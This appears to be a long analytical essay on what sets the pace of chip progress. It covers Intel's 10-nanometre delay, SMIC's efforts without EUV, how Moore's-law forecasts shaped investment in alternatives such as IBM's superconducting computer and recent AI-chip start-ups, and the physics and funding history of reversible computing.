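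If money set the pace by itself, rich companies wouldn't get stuck. Intel got stuck for about three years.

Intel began selling 14-nanometre chips in 2014 and planned to follow them with 10-nanometre chips about two years later. In 2015 it postponed the 10-nanometre chips to the second half of 2017. In 2018 it shipped a few low-end 10-nanometre laptop processors but moved volume production to 2019, when 10-nanometre laptop chips became widely available.

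Nothing suggests that Intel's process engineers lacked money. Intel spent about $13 billion on research and development in 2017, several times as much as TSMC. This comparison overstates Intel's relative spending on process research, because Intel's budget also paid for designing processors, while TSMC's customers design their own chips.

Intel had set an unusually hard target of fitting 2.7 times as many transistors in a given area, when a new generation normally doubles the number. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography wasn't ready, so the engineers had to make the finest patterns in several passes with older lithography, and each additional pass increased the risk of a defect that would ruin the chip. They also used a new metal, cobalt, for some of the wiring. In April 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company had taken on too much at once.

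If the process had arrived on time, Intel would have beaten Moore's law. It took five years, so transistor density doubled only about every three and a half years. American memory makers had made a similar mistake in the late 1970s.

Physical limits alone don't explain the delay either. In 2018, TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process, which had a density close to that of Intel's 10-nanometre process and didn't use EUV. Intel lacked a reliable combination of hundreds of manufacturing steps, and it could find one only by making wafers, measuring what went wrong and trying again.

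Money had a similarly limited effect on EUV itself. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to give the Dutch toolmaker ASML about €1.4 billion for research, and also bought 23% of its shares. EUV didn't enter volume production until about 2019, though the funding may have prevented a longer delay.

### China's attempt to catch up without EUV

China offers a larger test of whether money speeds progress. Its government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, a second in 2019 and a third in 2024. Together they have nearly 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in capital, and local governments and state banks have supplied additional money.

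The money helped China's largest foundry, SMIC, make 7-nanometre chips by 2021, about three years after TSMC. SMIC used older lithography machines, as TSMC had for its first 7-nanometre process. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in one of its main phones, although US export controls were meant to prevent China from making such chips.

SMIC's next step, to 5 nanometres, has taken much longer. TSMC and Samsung introduced 5-nanometre processes in 2020, using EUV machines, which the Dutch government has not let ASML sell to China. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had improved its 7-nanometre process again but still couldn't match the density of those 5-nanometre processes. SMIC's lag had grown from about three years to more than five.

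SMIC can print finer patterns by adding more passes with older machines, but each wafer then costs more and yields fewer working chips. State support can cover those losses, so it may keep a process running that a private company would abandon. The subsidy gives China advanced chips, but they are more expensive and less plentiful than TSMC's.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to volume production, so even 2030 would be fast.

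China's experience is better evidence about catching up than about advancing the state of the art. Its engineers know that EUV works, which ASML's engineers once didn't, but for political reasons they can't buy the lenses, mirrors and lasers that ASML gets from specialised suppliers. A foundry that is free to buy from ASML can get an EUV machine if it has the money, while SMIC faces an engineering problem that may take a decade to solve. A larger budget has shortened that wait but hasn't removed it.

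### Whether chip design waits for computers

One explanation, debated in online forums, is that the speed of existing computers limits how quickly engineers can design new ones. Engineers have to simulate a new chip on existing computers before they make it, to check that its logic is correct and that its signals arrive on time. If the next chip has twice as many transistors, simulating it takes perhaps twice as much computing, but the computers are also about twice as fast as those used for the last chip. Each generation would then take the same time to design, and chips would improve exponentially without any shared plan.

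One objection to the idea that simulation time sets the pace of Moore's law is that a chipmaker could buy more computers. If the simulations can run on many machines at once, a company with enough money could finish them sooner and get ahead of Moore's law. If each has to run step by step on a single fast processor, chip design should have slowed sharply when clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept to their trend.

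Defenders of the idea reply that engineers rewrote their simulators to run on many processors when they had to. Before then, the rewriting wasn't worth the trouble because faster processors were already speeding up the old programs. Critics find it too convenient that parallel software improved at just the rate needed to make up for stalled clock speeds. The defenders answer that companies plan chips years ahead and deliberately prepared the software to stay on schedule.

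That answer leaves little of the original claim. If companies bought as much simulation as their schedule required, the schedule set the pace and simulation was one of the expenses of meeting it. Chip designers pay heavily to shorten the wait. Nvidia, for example, uses large special-purpose machines from the design-software company Cadence to imitate its chips before they are built. But there is a limit to how much time this can save.

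Suppose a design takes 24 months and engineers spend 30% of that time waiting for simulations. Doubling the computing power would save 3.6 months. Even infinitely fast computers would save only 7.2 months, leaving almost 17 months of human work. Buying more computers would soon stop being worthwhile unless something also did the engineers' work faster. This is why the dispute matters for forecasts about AI systems that do chip research.

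Manufacturing involves a delay that is harder to shorten by spending more. A wafer for an advanced chip takes about three months to complete every step. Engineers can test parts of the process separately in less time, but they have to wait until the wafer is finished to learn how a change affects the chips. A richer company can test more changes at once, but it still gets only about eight full rounds in two years.

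## Whether reliance on trend forecasts holds back disruptive technology

A new kind of chip takes years to develop, and silicon keeps improving in the meantime. Anyone deciding whether to fund one has to compare it with the silicon chips that will be on sale when it is ready. For decades, investors could use Moore's law to estimate how good those chips would be. Some engineers think that relying on these forecasts has kept money from disruptive technologies, meaning those that would need new devices, tools or ways of programming.

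### A target that moves

If a start-up needs six years to develop a device ten times better than today's silicon chips, its prospects depend on how fast silicon improves.

| | Silicon doubles every two years | Silicon doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in silicon by the launch | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| The new device's advantage at launch | 1.25 times | 3.5 times |
| Time until silicon catches up | 8 months | 7 years |
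| The same, if the launch is a year late | already behind | 6 years |

An investor who expects silicon to double every two years should refuse to fund the device, because an eight-month lead would hardly repay the cost of a factory. If doubling now takes four years, the investor has turned down a device that would have led for seven years, and will probably never find out. An investor who expects silicon to slow down too soon can make the opposite mistake and pay for a device that is obsolete shortly after launch.

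The table assumes that the new device doesn't improve after its launch. If it improved as fast as silicon, it would keep its lead indefinitely. If it doubled every four years while silicon doubled every two, the eight-month lead would stretch to about 15 months. New technologies often have a lot of room to improve, but improvements take money, and silicon has far more customers to provide it.

### When a specialised chip pays

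A similar calculation applies to chips made of ordinary silicon that do only certain kinds of work. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) worked out when such a specialised chip is a better buy than a universal processor, which can run any program. The specialised chip is faster at its own job, but fewer customers share the cost of designing it.

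Take an order of 150,000 specialised chips. Preparing the design for production on an older process costs about $30 million, or $200 a chip, and making each chip costs another $50. A universal processor also costs $50 to make, but its share of the fixed costs is only about $50. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer can therefore have two and a half universal processors. If the buyer replaces each after four years, they last ten years in all, and each is faster than the one before. The specialised chip has to beat their average performance over that time:

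speed-up needed = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here T is the number of years, and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement in universal processors' performance per dollar. From 2000 to 2004, that improvement was 48% a year. At that rate, the specialised chip must be 12.6 times as fast as the first universal processor. At the 8% rate of 2008 to 2013, it must be only 1.5 times as fast.

Thompson and Spanuth used the formula to find the smallest order that would pay for a given speed-up.

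| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The smallest orders aren't realistic. With an order of 27,000, each specialised chip costs as much as 12 universal processors, so the formula assumes that its owner uses it for 46 years. The 8% is also doubtful, because it comes from an official US price index that the economist David Byrne and others have argued missed much of the improvement after Intel changed how it set prices. The direction of the effect is still sound. As the 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out, it doesn't depend on specialised chips being made in better factories, because both kinds of chip can use the newest process.

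Buyers in this model know how fast universal processors will improve. A buyer in 2008 who still expected 48% annual improvement would have demanded a 12.6-fold speed-up from a specialised processor when 1.5-fold was enough. Some buyers were slow to change. Improvement in universal processors slowed sharply around 2005, yet until 2010 only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors.

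Outdated forecasts may not have caused that delay, because specialised chips also need new software. Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting a program costs $11 a line. At that rate, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the cost of switching. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million, far more than the chip itself costs. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialised processor called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006. They discontinued the processor line three years later, partly because it was hard to program.

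A single very large customer can justify a specialised chip. In 2013 Google estimated that it would have to double its data centres if people used its voice search for three minutes a day. It spent tens of millions of dollars on a chip that only ran neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit, and said the gain equalled seven years of Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, that is an 11-fold improvement.

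### When to wait for a faster computer

Buyers can rely on the trend too, by putting off a purchase. In 1999 a group at the University of Arizona's observatory worked out, half in jest, when a scientist with a long calculation should do so. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer, and the scientist waits s months before buying a new one, the result arrives after

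s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

The first month of waiting cuts the running time by about 3.85%. This saves more than a month only if the calculation would take more than 26 months, so a shorter one finishes soonest if it starts at once. A 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if it is delayed by a year, because the new computer then takes only 26 months.

A calculation is worth delaying only if it would take longer on current computers than the doubling time divided by ln 2, so the threshold rises when progress slows. With a doubling every four years, it is 69 months, and very few calculations are worth delaying. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the 1999 calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the faster computer never arrived, a scientist who had waited a year for it would have lost that year.

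The formula also leaves out the value of getting an answer early, which can outweigh the money saved by waiting. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer for studying the interiors of stars. Soon after its builders finished it, processors had become four times as fast, and 16 new ones could have matched the whole machine. But the old machine had already made a new method of analysis practical.

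A scientist can count on a faster computer next year only because other people are buying this year's and so paying for the next generation. If everyone waited, the industry would lack the money to develop the faster computer.

### IBM's superconducting computer

From 1964 to 1983, IBM made a large bet against the trend by trying to develop a replacement for silicon, which its researchers expected to reach its limits. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the project.

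Some metals become superconductors, losing all electrical resistance, when cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a doctoral student at Cambridge, predicted that a current could flow between two superconductors through a thin barrier. The resulting device, the Josephson junction, can act as a very fast switch that gives off little heat. In the late 1950s about 100 IBM staff had worked on an earlier superconducting switch, with funding from the US Air Force, but they couldn't shrink it fast enough.

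The new project aimed for computers at least ten and perhaps a hundred times as fast as silicon ones. Its leader, Wilhelm Anacker, estimated in 1980 that a mainframe performing 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat if IBM built it with the best silicon technology. The circuits of a superconducting mainframe would give off less than 10 watts. Cooling them with liquid helium was expensive, but Anacker expected the silicon machine to need expensive cooling too.

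Between 100 and 125 people worked on the project. One account puts its total cost at $300 million, while others put IBM's spending at more than $20 million a year, which would come to about $380 million over 19 years. The researchers had to find materials that could survive repeated cooling from room temperature to −270 °C, and eventually chose niobium over lead.

Factories could make Josephson junctions with the same lithography as silicon transistors, so the researchers expected both to shrink at the same rate and the superconducting computer to keep its lead.

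J. C. Logue took over the project in 1981, and only three of the 15 engineers and scientists in its technical leadership recommended continuing. IBM gave the project two more years and ended it in September 1983. Logue later wrote that its 125 members "could not compete with the thousands of people" improving silicon. The two technologies used the same lithography, but silicon had a much larger market to pay for everything else.

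De Liso and colleagues attribute IBM's decision to start the project to what the historian Edward Constant called a presumptive anomaly. Engineers sometimes look for a replacement for a technology that still works well because they have reason to think it will fail under future conditions. Constant's example was the jet engine. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, the speed of propeller aircraft rose from 200 to 400 miles an hour. But researchers had calculated early on that propellers would work badly near the speed of sound, about 770 miles an hour, and engineers began developing jets while propeller aircraft were still improving.

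With jets, the expected limit arrived soon enough for the people who had prepared for it to benefit, but silicon's limits arrived much later than IBM expected. If silicon computers doubled in speed every two years, they would make up a tenfold disadvantage in less than seven years and a hundredfold one in about 13.

An established technology might even improve faster because a rival has appeared. Economists call this the sailing-ship effect, after the idea that shipbuilders improved sailing ships in response to steamships. If this happens, a new device has to compete with a better technology than past trends suggest. De Liso and colleagues looked for the effect in silicon because IBM, then the world's largest computer maker, had publicly announced that it might stop using the material. They found no sign that the threat caused silicon's improvement.

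They call the superconducting computer a "false-failed innovation", one that companies abandon but that later succeeds under other conditions. Their reason is that the Canadian company D-Wave used Josephson junctions in the quantum computers it began selling in the 2010s. That seems generous, because a quantum computer is a different kind of machine and nobody has yet sold the fast general-purpose computer that IBM wanted. Japan's government and its electronics companies continued the work until 1990, with nearly $135 million from one government laboratory alone. They built a working processor with 24,000 junctions, but it didn't displace silicon either.

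IBM's project fits poorly with the claim that reliance on Moore's law deprives competing technologies of investment. IBM funded one for 19 years because it doubted the trend would continue, and it would have saved the money if it had believed the forecast.

### Whether Moore's law narrows research

Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) argue in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* that Moore's law harms research even when its forecasts are correct, because it leads engineers to measure every idea by the number of transistors on a chip. They call this an "intellectual tyranny". For example, a better way to connect the parts of a computer with light wouldn't count as progress under Moore's law, because it wouldn't add any transistors. Neither would a quantum computer that solved a particular problem far more efficiently.

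Some critics of trend forecasts argue that even people who announce the end of Moore's law still describe the future in its terms, as "more Moore" or "beyond Moore". They want researchers to start with a problem and design the materials, devices, wiring and software together to solve it. They propose calling this approach Feynman's Mandate, after the physicist's 1959 talk on how much smaller machines could be made.

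The paper supports its argument mostly with philosophy and psychology, such as the finding that people overvalue ideas that are easy to understand. It doesn't identify a promising project that lost its funding because of Moore's law. The industry's roadmap also included more consideration of alternatives than the accusation implies. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a history of the search for a successor to the silicon transistor, describes the roadmap's reviews of new devices, which began in 2001. The first reviewers expected no candidate to beat silicon on all four of speed, energy, density and cost, and most fell short on several.

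Khan's history supports a narrower version of the complaint. In 2009 the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, a research programme run by American chipmakers, began comparing how its candidate devices performed in circuits, such as one that adds two numbers. Several looked better in complex circuits than they had as single switches, because they could do the same job with fewer parts. In a later comparison, wiring accounted for more of the energy use and delay than the switches did. Reviewers who only compared one new switch with one transistor would have missed both results.

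Some researchers feared that comparing their new devices with silicon would end their projects, but afterwards said they understood the industry's problem better and had changed their designs. The comparisons thus helped the inventors, provided that each comparison covered a whole circuit.

### Why companies underfund successors to silicon

DeBenedictis, the Sandia engineer who worked on the roadmap, thinks expectations affect how much money computing as a whole attracts. He told Muehlhauser in the interview that when people make plans, they treat some ideas as unlimited and give them attention and capital. His examples were Californian house prices until 2008, and computing until people began to say that Moore's law was ending. He contrasted these with railways, which people think have little room to grow.

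If DeBenedictis is right, a forecast that silicon is near its limits might lead investors to conclude that computing as a whole has matured and to put their money outside computing rather than into silicon's rivals.

DeBenedictis saw plenty of room for improvement. The interview lists ten kinds of advance that might follow the shrinking of transistors, including better algorithms, optical connections and new kinds of accelerator, each perhaps improving computing by 10 to 100 times. Ten gains of about 32 times each would multiply to 10¹⁵, compared with the 10¹² that DeBenedictis credited to shrinking between 1965 and 2020, but the gains probably overlap, so the product is too high. DeBenedictis also expected these advances to be harder to fund, because shrinking had given companies and governments one clear goal, while the alternatives need many separate investments with less obvious purposes.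 Some would also need new design software and engineers retrained in a different kind of logic.

In a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, Khan argues that a successor to the transistor needs basic research, which the industry's corporate laboratories have largely stopped doing. Companies also have little incentive to pursue this research, because success would make much of the expertise they have built over decades of processing silicon less valuable.

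A company's rivals might also benefit from its research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) studied 800,000 scientific publications by American companies from 1980 to 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Over the period, rivals' use of the research grew faster than the companies' own use.

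Society loses more from this than any one company does. NNCTA, a US network of researchers that assesses critical technologies, estimates that each year of improvement in chips is worth between $600 billion and $1 trillion to society, counting the benefits in later years. The chip industry's total sales in 2016 were $343 billion, so chipmakers collect only part of that value, and a company that pays for basic research collects even less.

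Chipmakers together spent little on developing a successor. Members of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative each paid about $1 million a year, less than Intel spent on research and development in an hour in 2017. The federal government added $2.75 million a year until 2012, and states and universities also contributed. The programme gave its members access to researchers at 34 universities.

Public funding didn't grow to fill the gap. In 2005 and 2006 DARPA spent about $80 million on programmes to explore alternatives to silicon, but by 2012 it had turned mainly to quantum computing. It returned to new chip materials and designs in a later programme, which AIwire (2018) linked to competition with China.

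Companies would underfund basic research even without Moore's law, because they can't keep its benefits to themselves. A reliable forecast could worsen the problem by making a successor technology seem less urgent. But the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative began because chipmakers expected the trend to end, and its budget was still small, which suggests that the companies' incentives mattered more than their forecasts.

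IBM was an exception. In 2014 it announced $3 billion for chip research, much of it on replacements for silicon. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* reports that graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, had disappointed IBM's researchers because a graphene transistor doesn't switch off properly. They had more hope for carbon nanotubes, which improved performance or energy efficiency fivefold in simulations. But IBM's Supratik Guha thought they had only two or three years to learn how to place billions of nanotubes in neat rows. If silicon had kept doubling every two years, it would have matched a fivefold gain in less than five years. Silicon's progress slowed instead, and engineers still haven't turned nanotubes into a commercial processor.

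### Why refusing was often right

Defenders of the investors can point out that silicon usually improved as forecast. On one standard set of test programs, universal computers improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005, or 12-fold in six years. Anyone who refused to fund a device that in six years would be ten times better than current chips made the right decision. After 2005 the rate fell to 22% a year, or 3.3-fold in six years, and the same device would have been about three times better than silicon. Investors were right to compare new devices with the forecast for silicon, but after 2005 they needed to use the lower rate.

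People bought GPUs to play games, so GPUs didn't have to beat universal processors at general computing. Game-driven sales paid for better chips year after year, while superconducting computers never had a market that could do the same.

By the time users outside graphics became interested in GPUs, the chips had a large lead over conventional processors in work that can be split into many parts. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could do 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for one of Intel's server processors of that year, although the P100's clock ran at about a third of the speed. For years only the most determined programmers used GPUs for anything but graphics, until Nvidia released CUDA, software that made them easier to program.

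In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won a contest in labelling photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of them, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Thompson and Spanuth argue that neural networks would have remained a marginal field without GPUs. Sales to gamers had already funded GPUs, so their funding did not depend on anyone forecasting AI.

Not every technology can take this route. GPUs needed a new way of programming, but ordinary foundries could make them from ordinary transistors. A new kind of switch also needs new manufacturing steps, and its first market may not be large enough to pay for them. Superconductors found a first market in hospital scanners, but engineers have learned little from making scanner magnets about how to make millions of tiny switches.

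### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Some people expect forecasts of the end of Moore's law to help competing technologies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that its end "unleashes lots of new opportunities". Kressel, in *The end of Moore’s Law?*, gives an investor's view that fears of stagnation in computing are premature, even though transistors are reaching their physical limits. If they are right, start-ups with unusual technology should find it easier to raise money as progress in silicon slows.

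Several such companies announced large sums in 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Technology | Funding announced |
|---|---|---|
| EnCharge AI | analog chips that calculate with electric charge | more than $100 million, February 2025 |
| Celestial AI | optical links between chips | $250 million, March 2025 |
| Substrate | lithography with X-rays | $100 million, October 2025 |
| Unconventional AI | new chips modelled on the brain's efficiency | $475 million, December 2025 |
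| Mythic | analog chips that calculate inside memory | $125 million, December 2025 |
| Neurophos | chips that calculate with light | $110 million, January 2026 |

These six sums total about $1.2 billion. Venture capitalists invested about $113 million in all AI chip start-ups in 2016, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Unconventional AI alone raised four times that amount. This counts against the fear that investors would treat computing like railways once Moore's law faltered.

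It is much weaker evidence that the forecasts attracted the investment. Mythic nearly ran out of money in 2022, even though people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for years and IBM had announced its $3 billion in 2014. Three years later, Mythic raised $125 million. The main change in those years was the AI boom, which greatly increased demand for computing power and the electricity to run it.

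The trend that these start-ups have to beat hasn't ended, either. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a chip that takes six years to develop has to offer 11 times the performance per dollar of today's chips just to match its competitors at launch. An investor who compared price-performance alone would find that a start-up needs a larger improvement than under Moore's law.

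The start-ups have a better chance on energy. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years, as it has since 2000 according to Koomey's figures, they would have to beat only a fivefold improvement after six years. Most of the companies in the table promise to save energy, either in calculation or in moving data, where silicon has made slow progress.

Some of the money also goes to technologies that help silicon. In December 2025 the chip company Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, whose optical links connect ordinary chips, for $3.25 billion. That month the US government offered up to $150 million to xLight, which is developing a brighter light source for the lithography machines that chipmakers already use. Substrate wants to replace those machines, but its aim is still to print better silicon chips. Such companies gain if silicon continues to improve, so funding them isn't a bet against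 the trend.

The sums are large for start-ups but small for chipmaking. Intel alone plans to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 17 times as much as the six companies together raised. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that researchers can't easily try radical ideas if each attempt costs $100 million or takes two years. At $100 million per attempt, most of these companies have raised enough for one.

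## Whether the energy limit is a matter of choice: reversible computing

A reversible computer erases no information, so in principle it could use less energy than the minimum that the Landauer limit or the thermal noise floor sets for an ordinary chip. The idea has attracted very little money. In its 2024 funding round, Vaire Computing, the London start-up that has come closest to a useful reversible chip, raised less than a twentieth as much as any of six other chip start-ups did in 2025 and early 2026. Those six raised $1.2 billion in total.

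In 2014 DeBenedictis, the Sandia engineer who worked on the roadmap, told Muehlhauser that he didn't know of anyone with funding for reversible computing. He thought a conclusive demonstration would prove there was plenty of room to make computers more efficient. If efficiency then stopped improving, it would be "a matter of choice not technology". He expected someone to demonstrate a circuit that used less than 1 kT per operation within a few years, but he didn't expect reversible computers to be in wide use by 2030.

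With more money, teams should have been able to build such a machine if he was right, but would have met the same obstacles if physics sets the pace.

### How a gate can keep its information

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input. Unlike an AND gate, a Toffoli gate is reversible. It takes three inputs, A, B and C, leaves A and B unchanged, and flips C only if A and B are both 1.

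| Inputs A, B, C | AND gate's output, from A and B | Toffoli gate's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

An AND gate takes in two bits, but with random inputs its output carries only 0.81 bits of information, so 1.19 bits are lost. A Toffoli gate has three inputs, A, B and C. Each of their eight possible combinations gives a different output, and a second Toffoli gate turns that output back into the inputs. When C is set to 0, the third output bit is "A and B", so the gate can do an AND gate's job.

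Landauer showed that the lost information has to turn into heat. The laws that govern atoms never merge two different states into one, so the difference between the inputs survives in the random motion of nearby atoms. The Toffoli gate only rearranges the eight states, so it loses no information that would have to become heat.

Today's chips use so much energy that avoiding only this heat would save almost none of it. The physicist and engineer Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, described a larger saving to Muehlhauser in *Mike Frank on reversible computing*. A reliable signal needs at least about 40 kT of energy, and an ordinary gate turns all of it into heat at each operation. A reversible gate needs an equally strong signal but can return most of the energy to the power supply.

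To recover the energy stored on a charged wire, the circuit has to connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage and then lower that voltage slowly. It can do this only if another part of the chip still records whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the chip has erased that record, it may connect a wire at 1 volt to a supply at 0 volts, and the charge rushes out and its energy turns into heat.

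### Running a program backwards

Gates that never discard anything accumulate intermediate results. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer thought these would soon fill the computer's memory and concluded that reversible computing was a dead end. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the intermediate results without erasing them. The computer runs the program forward and keeps every intermediate result. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks and leaves only the input and the answer.

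This takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation and may need a lot of memory. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by running parts of the program backwards along the way. Suppose a program has 1,024 stages of equal length, and the computer has to store its whole state to keep the result of a stage.

| Method | Stages run, forward or backward | Most states stored at once |
|---|---|---|
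| Ordinary computing | 1,024 | 1 |
| Keep everything, then run backwards | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Clear up after every 32 stages, then once at the end | 3,969 | 63 |
| Clear up after every 2 stages, every 4, every 8 and so on | 59,049 | 11 |

The third method takes almost four times as long as ordinary computing but stores only 63 states instead of 1,024. Frank told Muehlhauser that some extra time or memory is probably unavoidable, and that he and a colleague had proved this in a limited setting.

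Designers can limit this overhead by using reversible circuits only where they save the most energy and ordinary ones elsewhere, because erasing a bit takes so little energy compared with a signal's. In *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Clarke about a patent application for such hybrid chips.

### Charging a wire slowly

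The technique for getting a signal's energy back is called adiabatic switching. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to the full supply voltage V. If the wire and the gates attached to it have capacitance C, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half stays on the wire until the chip discharges it, and the other half, ½CV², immediately turns into heat in the transistor.

An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually over a time τ. The charge CV then flows as a steady current of CV/τ. A current I flowing through a resistance R for a time τ produces I²Rτ of heat, so

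heat = (CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) × CV²

The formula holds when τ is much longer than RC, the time the wire would need to charge by itself. Doubling the charging time then halves the heat.

A wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), charged from a 1-volt supply through a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, has a time constant (RC) of 10 picoseconds. Switching it abruptly wastes 500 attojoules. Many adiabatic designs divide each clock cycle into four steps, so at 1 gigahertz each step lasts 250 picoseconds. Charging the wire over that time wastes 40 attojoules, or 92% less. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (DeBenedictis, 2025) similarly estimates that adiabatic circuits can return around 90% of their energy at 1 gigahertz, and 99% or more at lower speeds, if losses in the power supply are left out.

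When transistors switch more slowly, each chip performs fewer operations per second, and its transistors leak current for longer during each operation. Suppose leakage in the example wastes 1 attojoule every 250 picoseconds.

| Charging time | Heat from charging | Heat from leakage | Total | Chips needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, at 1 GHz | 500 aJ | 1 aJ | 501 aJ | 1 |
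| 250 picoseconds | 40 aJ | 1 aJ | 41 aJ | 1 |
| 2.5 nanoseconds | 4 aJ | 10 aJ | 14 aJ | 10 |
| 25 nanoseconds | 0.4 aJ | 100 aJ | 100 aJ | 100 |

The total energy wasted is lowest, at about 13 attojoules, when leakage and charging waste equal amounts. A buyer would then need six chips to replace one, and they would use about a fortieth of the energy.

Whether reversible chips save money depends on what chips cost. Earley told FirstPrinciples that two reversible chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed for half the power bill. But an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one that draws 700 watts for five years uses only about $2,500 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Buying a second chip would therefore cost far more than the $1,250 it saved. The comparison was more favourable in 2014, when DeBenedictis told Muehlhauser that a computer cost about as much to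 power over its lifetime as to buy. It would improve again if chips got much cheaper, or if a data centre couldn't get more electricity at any reasonable price.

Earley's answer is to stack the circuits in many layers, which isn't possible with ordinary chips because the inner layers would overheat. But Earley told Clarke that reversible chips would bring little or no benefit for programs that must run one step after another, since extra chips can't make up for the lower speed.

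### Thirty years of test chips

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended in 1984 that chip designers use reversible logic to save energy. In the early 1990s DARPA paid for an experimental processor that recycled some of its energy, and it worked. From 1997 to 1999 a group at MIT, which Frank had joined as a doctoral student, built several fully reversible processors. These processors showed that a general-purpose computer could be reversible, though the group hadn't optimised them.

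Then funding ran short. Frank told Quanta Magazine that grant reviewers would say, "This stuff sounds really useful, industry should be funding it", but that companies had "no idea what you're talking about". Ordinary chips were improving exponentially, so few people in industry worried about saving energy decades later. Frank left the field for a while and opened an internet café.

Frank blames some of the lack of interest on mistaken beliefs about physics. One was that John von Neumann had proved that every binary decision must release kT ln 2 of heat. Von Neumann had only made a brief remark in a lecture, without analysis. Frank had also collected about 15 supposed proofs that reversible computing was impossible, each with a known error.

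Frank later started a research group at Sandia, but its budgets were small. In *Why reversible computing is the only way forward for general digital computing*, Frank (2019) reports $250,000 for the first year of work on an energy-recycling power supply and $300,000 for the second. In 2017, Intel spent about $250,000 on research every ten minutes. A separate project on superconducting circuits had $1.5 million over three years.

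DeBenedictis (2026) now gives a different account of the problem in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. By the paper's count, about a dozen research programmes have made test chips that recycle energy. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis describes an "infinite loop" in which, after each programme, people blamed the lack of progress on problems such as leakage or poor design tools. The next team then told its funders that these were acceptable risks, got its money and built a similar chip.

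On this account, funders paid many times for a result they already had. The 2025 paper also argues that larger chips needed an advance in physical science, so more circuit tests were bound to give the same result. That is hard to reconcile with the 2014 claim that choice was the only obstacle.

Industry also paid more attention than Frank's story suggests. Vaire lists a former leader of a reversible computing team at Intel's research laboratories among its staff, and its vice president of technology previously ran a research programme on the subject at Arm. Neither Intel nor Arm has put a reversible processor on the market.

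### What Vaire has measured

Earley and the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini founded Vaire in 2021. Kahn (2025) reports that the company worked in secret for its first three years with $500,000. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that it raised a further $4.5 million in July 2024. Vaire hired Frank that year.

Its first test chip, Ice River, puts reversible circuits and a power supply that recycles energy on the same piece of silicon. Frank says that no earlier chip had both. In an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

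Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, compared with ordinary switching, an array of capacitors used 1.77 times less energy (a 44% saving) and a circuit that adds numbers used 1.41 times less (29%). Simulations had predicted a factor of two, or 50%, and some articles published before the test gave that figure.

The adder's 29% is a modest gain by industry standards. If ordinary chips double in efficiency every 2.6 years, they improve by a factor of 1.41 in 1.3 years.

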